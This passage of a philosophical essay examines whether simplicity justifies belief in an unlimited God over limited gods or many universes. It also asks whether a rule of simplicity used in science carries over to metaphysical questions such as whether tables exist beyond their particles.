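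Swinburne argues that infinity is simpler than any particular huge number because we can understand infinity without understanding that number. Gwiazda replies that we can also understand the number without understanding infinity, so by this test neither is simpler. Swinburne could say instead that God's power has zero limits, and that zero is a simple number. Miller objects that power seems a more natural thing to measure than lack of power.

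Gwiazda also argues that Swinburne's views make infinity no simpler than 1. A being with a single unit of power would then be as simple as God. Miller answers that such a weak being could hardly have made a universe. This is a good reply because Swinburne's thesis ranks only hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well.

Swinburne also appeals to scientific practice. He cites the old belief that light travels infinitely fast and Newton's belief that gravity does. Gwiazda suggests other reasons for such beliefs, including reluctance to contradict Aristotle and a psychological bias toward the ends of a scale. Miller adds the example of an infinitely old universe, which most scientists accepted until the early twentieth century. The chemist Walther Nernst told a younger physicist that denying it would betray "the very foundations of science".

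Scientists later found strong evidence against all three of these beliefs. Light and gravity both travel at a finite speed, and the evidence now favors a universe of finite age. Miller says the later discovery about gravity does not matter because the earlier belief was reasonable on the evidence people had. That may be so, but scientists could correct these beliefs by observation, and we have no comparable way to check whether God's power has a limit.

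### Miller's comparison with laws of nature

Mark Wynn objects that a being can have unlimited power in only one way, but can fall short of it in countless ways. Even if each limited God is less probable than an unlimited one, all the limited ones together might be more probable.

Miller's answer is the most promising part of his defence. Suppose there are a million protons and we have measured a thousand, all with the same charge. One hypothesis is that every proton has this charge. Another is that exactly one unmeasured proton has a different charge, and this has 999,000 versions, one for each proton that might be the exception. All these hypotheses fit the measurements perfectly. If we still think it more probable that there is no exception, we must have given the first hypothesis more than 999,000 times the prior probability of each rival. Miller thinks unlimited power is like a law without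 exceptions, and that a God who could do everything except scratch his left ear would be like a universe with one odd proton.

Swinburne makes a similar comparison with Newton's law of gravity, under which even the smallest particle has the power to attract every other body in the universe. He thinks we accept this far-reaching power because it is simpler than a restricted one.

The argument succeeds against arbitrary exceptions like the left ear, but not every limit is an arbitrary exception. Swinburne's own example of a limited God, one who can rearrange matter but not create it, involves a general restriction. Newton's law of gravity has general restrictions too, since it gives bodies the power to attract but not to repel.

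A preference for laws without exceptions could also count against God's existence. Every person we have met has had a body and limited power, so "all persons have limited power" is a generalization with no known exceptions. Swinburne can reply that God is too different from us for this to be good evidence, and he does admit that God is a person only in a "somewhat analogical sense". But he also counts power, belief and choice as simple properties because we know them so well from ordinary persons. That argument relies on God resembling ordinary persons, so it is hard for him to also dismiss the generalization because God is too different from them.

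The need criterion leads to a different conclusion from Swinburne's. If we need God to explain the universe, we need a God with enough power to make it. Neither further power nor a limit on it would explain anything we observe, so we should leave open how powerful God is, just as Mill's rule left open the exact exponent in the law of gravity.

### God or many universes

Qureshi-Hurst tests Swinburne's criteria on an argument from physics. Small changes in some of the basic forces would have prevented life as we know it. For example, if the force that holds atomic nuclei together had been more than 0.5% stronger or weaker, stars would have made hardly any carbon or oxygen. Swinburne thinks God explains why the forces have values that allow life. Some physicists suggest instead that there are a great many universes with different values. A few would be bound to suit life, and we could only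 find ourselves in one of those.

Swinburne calls it "the height of irrationality" to postulate innumerable universes when one God would do. Qureshi-Hurst replies that this depends on what we count. God is one thing, but of a radically new kind, whereas we already know that at least one universe exists. If we count kinds, as she thinks we should in a case like this, many universes are the simpler choice. Swinburne includes both ways of counting in his list but does not say which matters more, so the list does not clearly favour either explanation.

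The difference between a simple theory and a simple world matters here too. Some versions of string theory, an attempt to unify gravity with quantum mechanics, have as many as 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and physicists have suggested that each might describe a real region with its own laws. A fairly compact theory might therefore imply a vast number of universes, so physicists have not just added them one at a time. Swinburne accepts this kind of reasoning when he defends the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, saying that a simple hypothesis "is no less simple for entailing complicated consequences". By the same rule, we should judge the simplicity of the physicists' theory by its laws, not by the number of universes it implies.

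Qureshi-Hurst also accuses Swinburne of switching between meanings of "simple". She says he supports his principle of simplicity with examples from mathematical physics and then applies it to God, who is not part of a mathematical theory. The accusation seems too harsh, because he has always said that simplicity has several facets. But his comparison between the exponents 2 and 2.00000000001 supports only a preference for simple mathematics, so it does little to show that one God is more probable than many universes.

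If both hypotheses explain the values of the forces, the need criterion does not rank them. That could change if physicists found independent evidence for a theory that implies other universes. We would then already have reason to accept those universes, and would not need God to explain why one of them suits life.

### Does a rule for science also work in metaphysics?

Philosophers also use simplicity for less ambitious questions in metaphysics, the study of what exists in the most general sense. Some ask whether a table exists in addition to the particles that make it up, or whether there are only particles arranged in the shape of a table. We would have the same experiences either way. Theodore Sider argues that there are only particles, partly because this theory posits less.

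In *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, Brenner defends this use of simplicity. Brenner thinks there is no good general argument that simpler theories are more likely to be true, even in science, and does not try to give one. Brenner argues instead that if we trust simplicity in science, it would be arbitrary not to trust it in metaphysics unless we can point to a relevant difference. The boundary between the two subjects is vague, and partly a historical accident of who took up which questions.

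Willard (2013), in *Against simplicity*, thinks there are relevant differences. Metaphysicians often start from the best available physics and ask what must exist for it to be true. When two answers fit the physics equally well, they use simplicity to break the tie. Willard considers three kinds of reason for trusting simplicity in science and argues that none of them carries over:

- Simpler theories may be more likely to pass experimental tests. But no measurement will settle whether there are tables or only particles.
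- Simple theories may have succeeded more often in the past. But metaphysics has no agreed record of successes, and its defeated theories often come back centuries later.
- Calling a theory simple may be a way of saying that it fits what scientists already accept. But metaphysicians share fewer assumptions, and each side's theory may fit its own.

Brenner's main reply is that these arguments fail in science too, so their failure in metaphysics does not make it a special case. Amie Thomasson had suggested another difference, that scientists turn to simplicity only after tests have reduced the number of theories. Brenner answers that infinitely many theories survive any set of tests. If simplicity can help us choose among those, it is hard to see why it could not help us choose among untested theories.

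Uriah Kriegel thought that scientists merely decline to assert that unnecessary things exist, while metaphysicians deny that they exist. Brenner's counterexample is the theory that all known life shares a common ancestor, because biologists reject the idea that life had several separate origins. They do reject it, but simplicity isn't their only reason. Separate lines of life would be much less likely to develop so many of the same traits. Metaphysicians who deny that tables exist have no such evidence, because nothing we observe is less probable if there are tables as well as particles.

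This suggests a difference that is not arbitrary. Many good reasons for preferring simple theories in science depend on a theory's predictions or on facts about its subject. Akaike's method favors simpler families of curves because they often predict new data better, but theories with and without tables predict the same data. Much like Swinburne, Brenner would answer that scientists' background facts themselves depend on simplicity. If that is right, the general principle applies everywhere and Brenner's conditional claim is hard to resist. But as the example of the doctored chemistry showed, we may need only a narrower assumption, such as that the laws of nature make no exception for one substance, and that assumption has no bearing on whether tables exist.

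Willard also suggests that the rule against unnecessary entities commits us to the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything has an explanation. Leibniz used this principle to argue for God, but most philosophers today reject the principle. Grünbaum points out that quantum physics gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay at a given time, and no reason why it decays then. The need criterion does not commit us to Leibniz's principle, because it is a rule about belief. We can require a reason to believe that something exists and still accept that some things happen for no reason.

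Under the need criterion, we should not posit anything beyond the particles if their arrangement already explains why the table holds up a cup, but this does not imply that there is no table. Similarly, if physicists cannot state their theories without referring to numbers, we have a reason to accept that numbers exist. If they can, the criterion does not settle whether numbers exist.

Sider and Swinburne want more than this, and for that they need simplicity to count as evidence. Brenner accepts that our judgement may be less reliable in metaphysics than in science. Measurements eventually showed that light does not travel infinitely fast, as people had thought, but no measurement will show whether Sider is wrong about tables.
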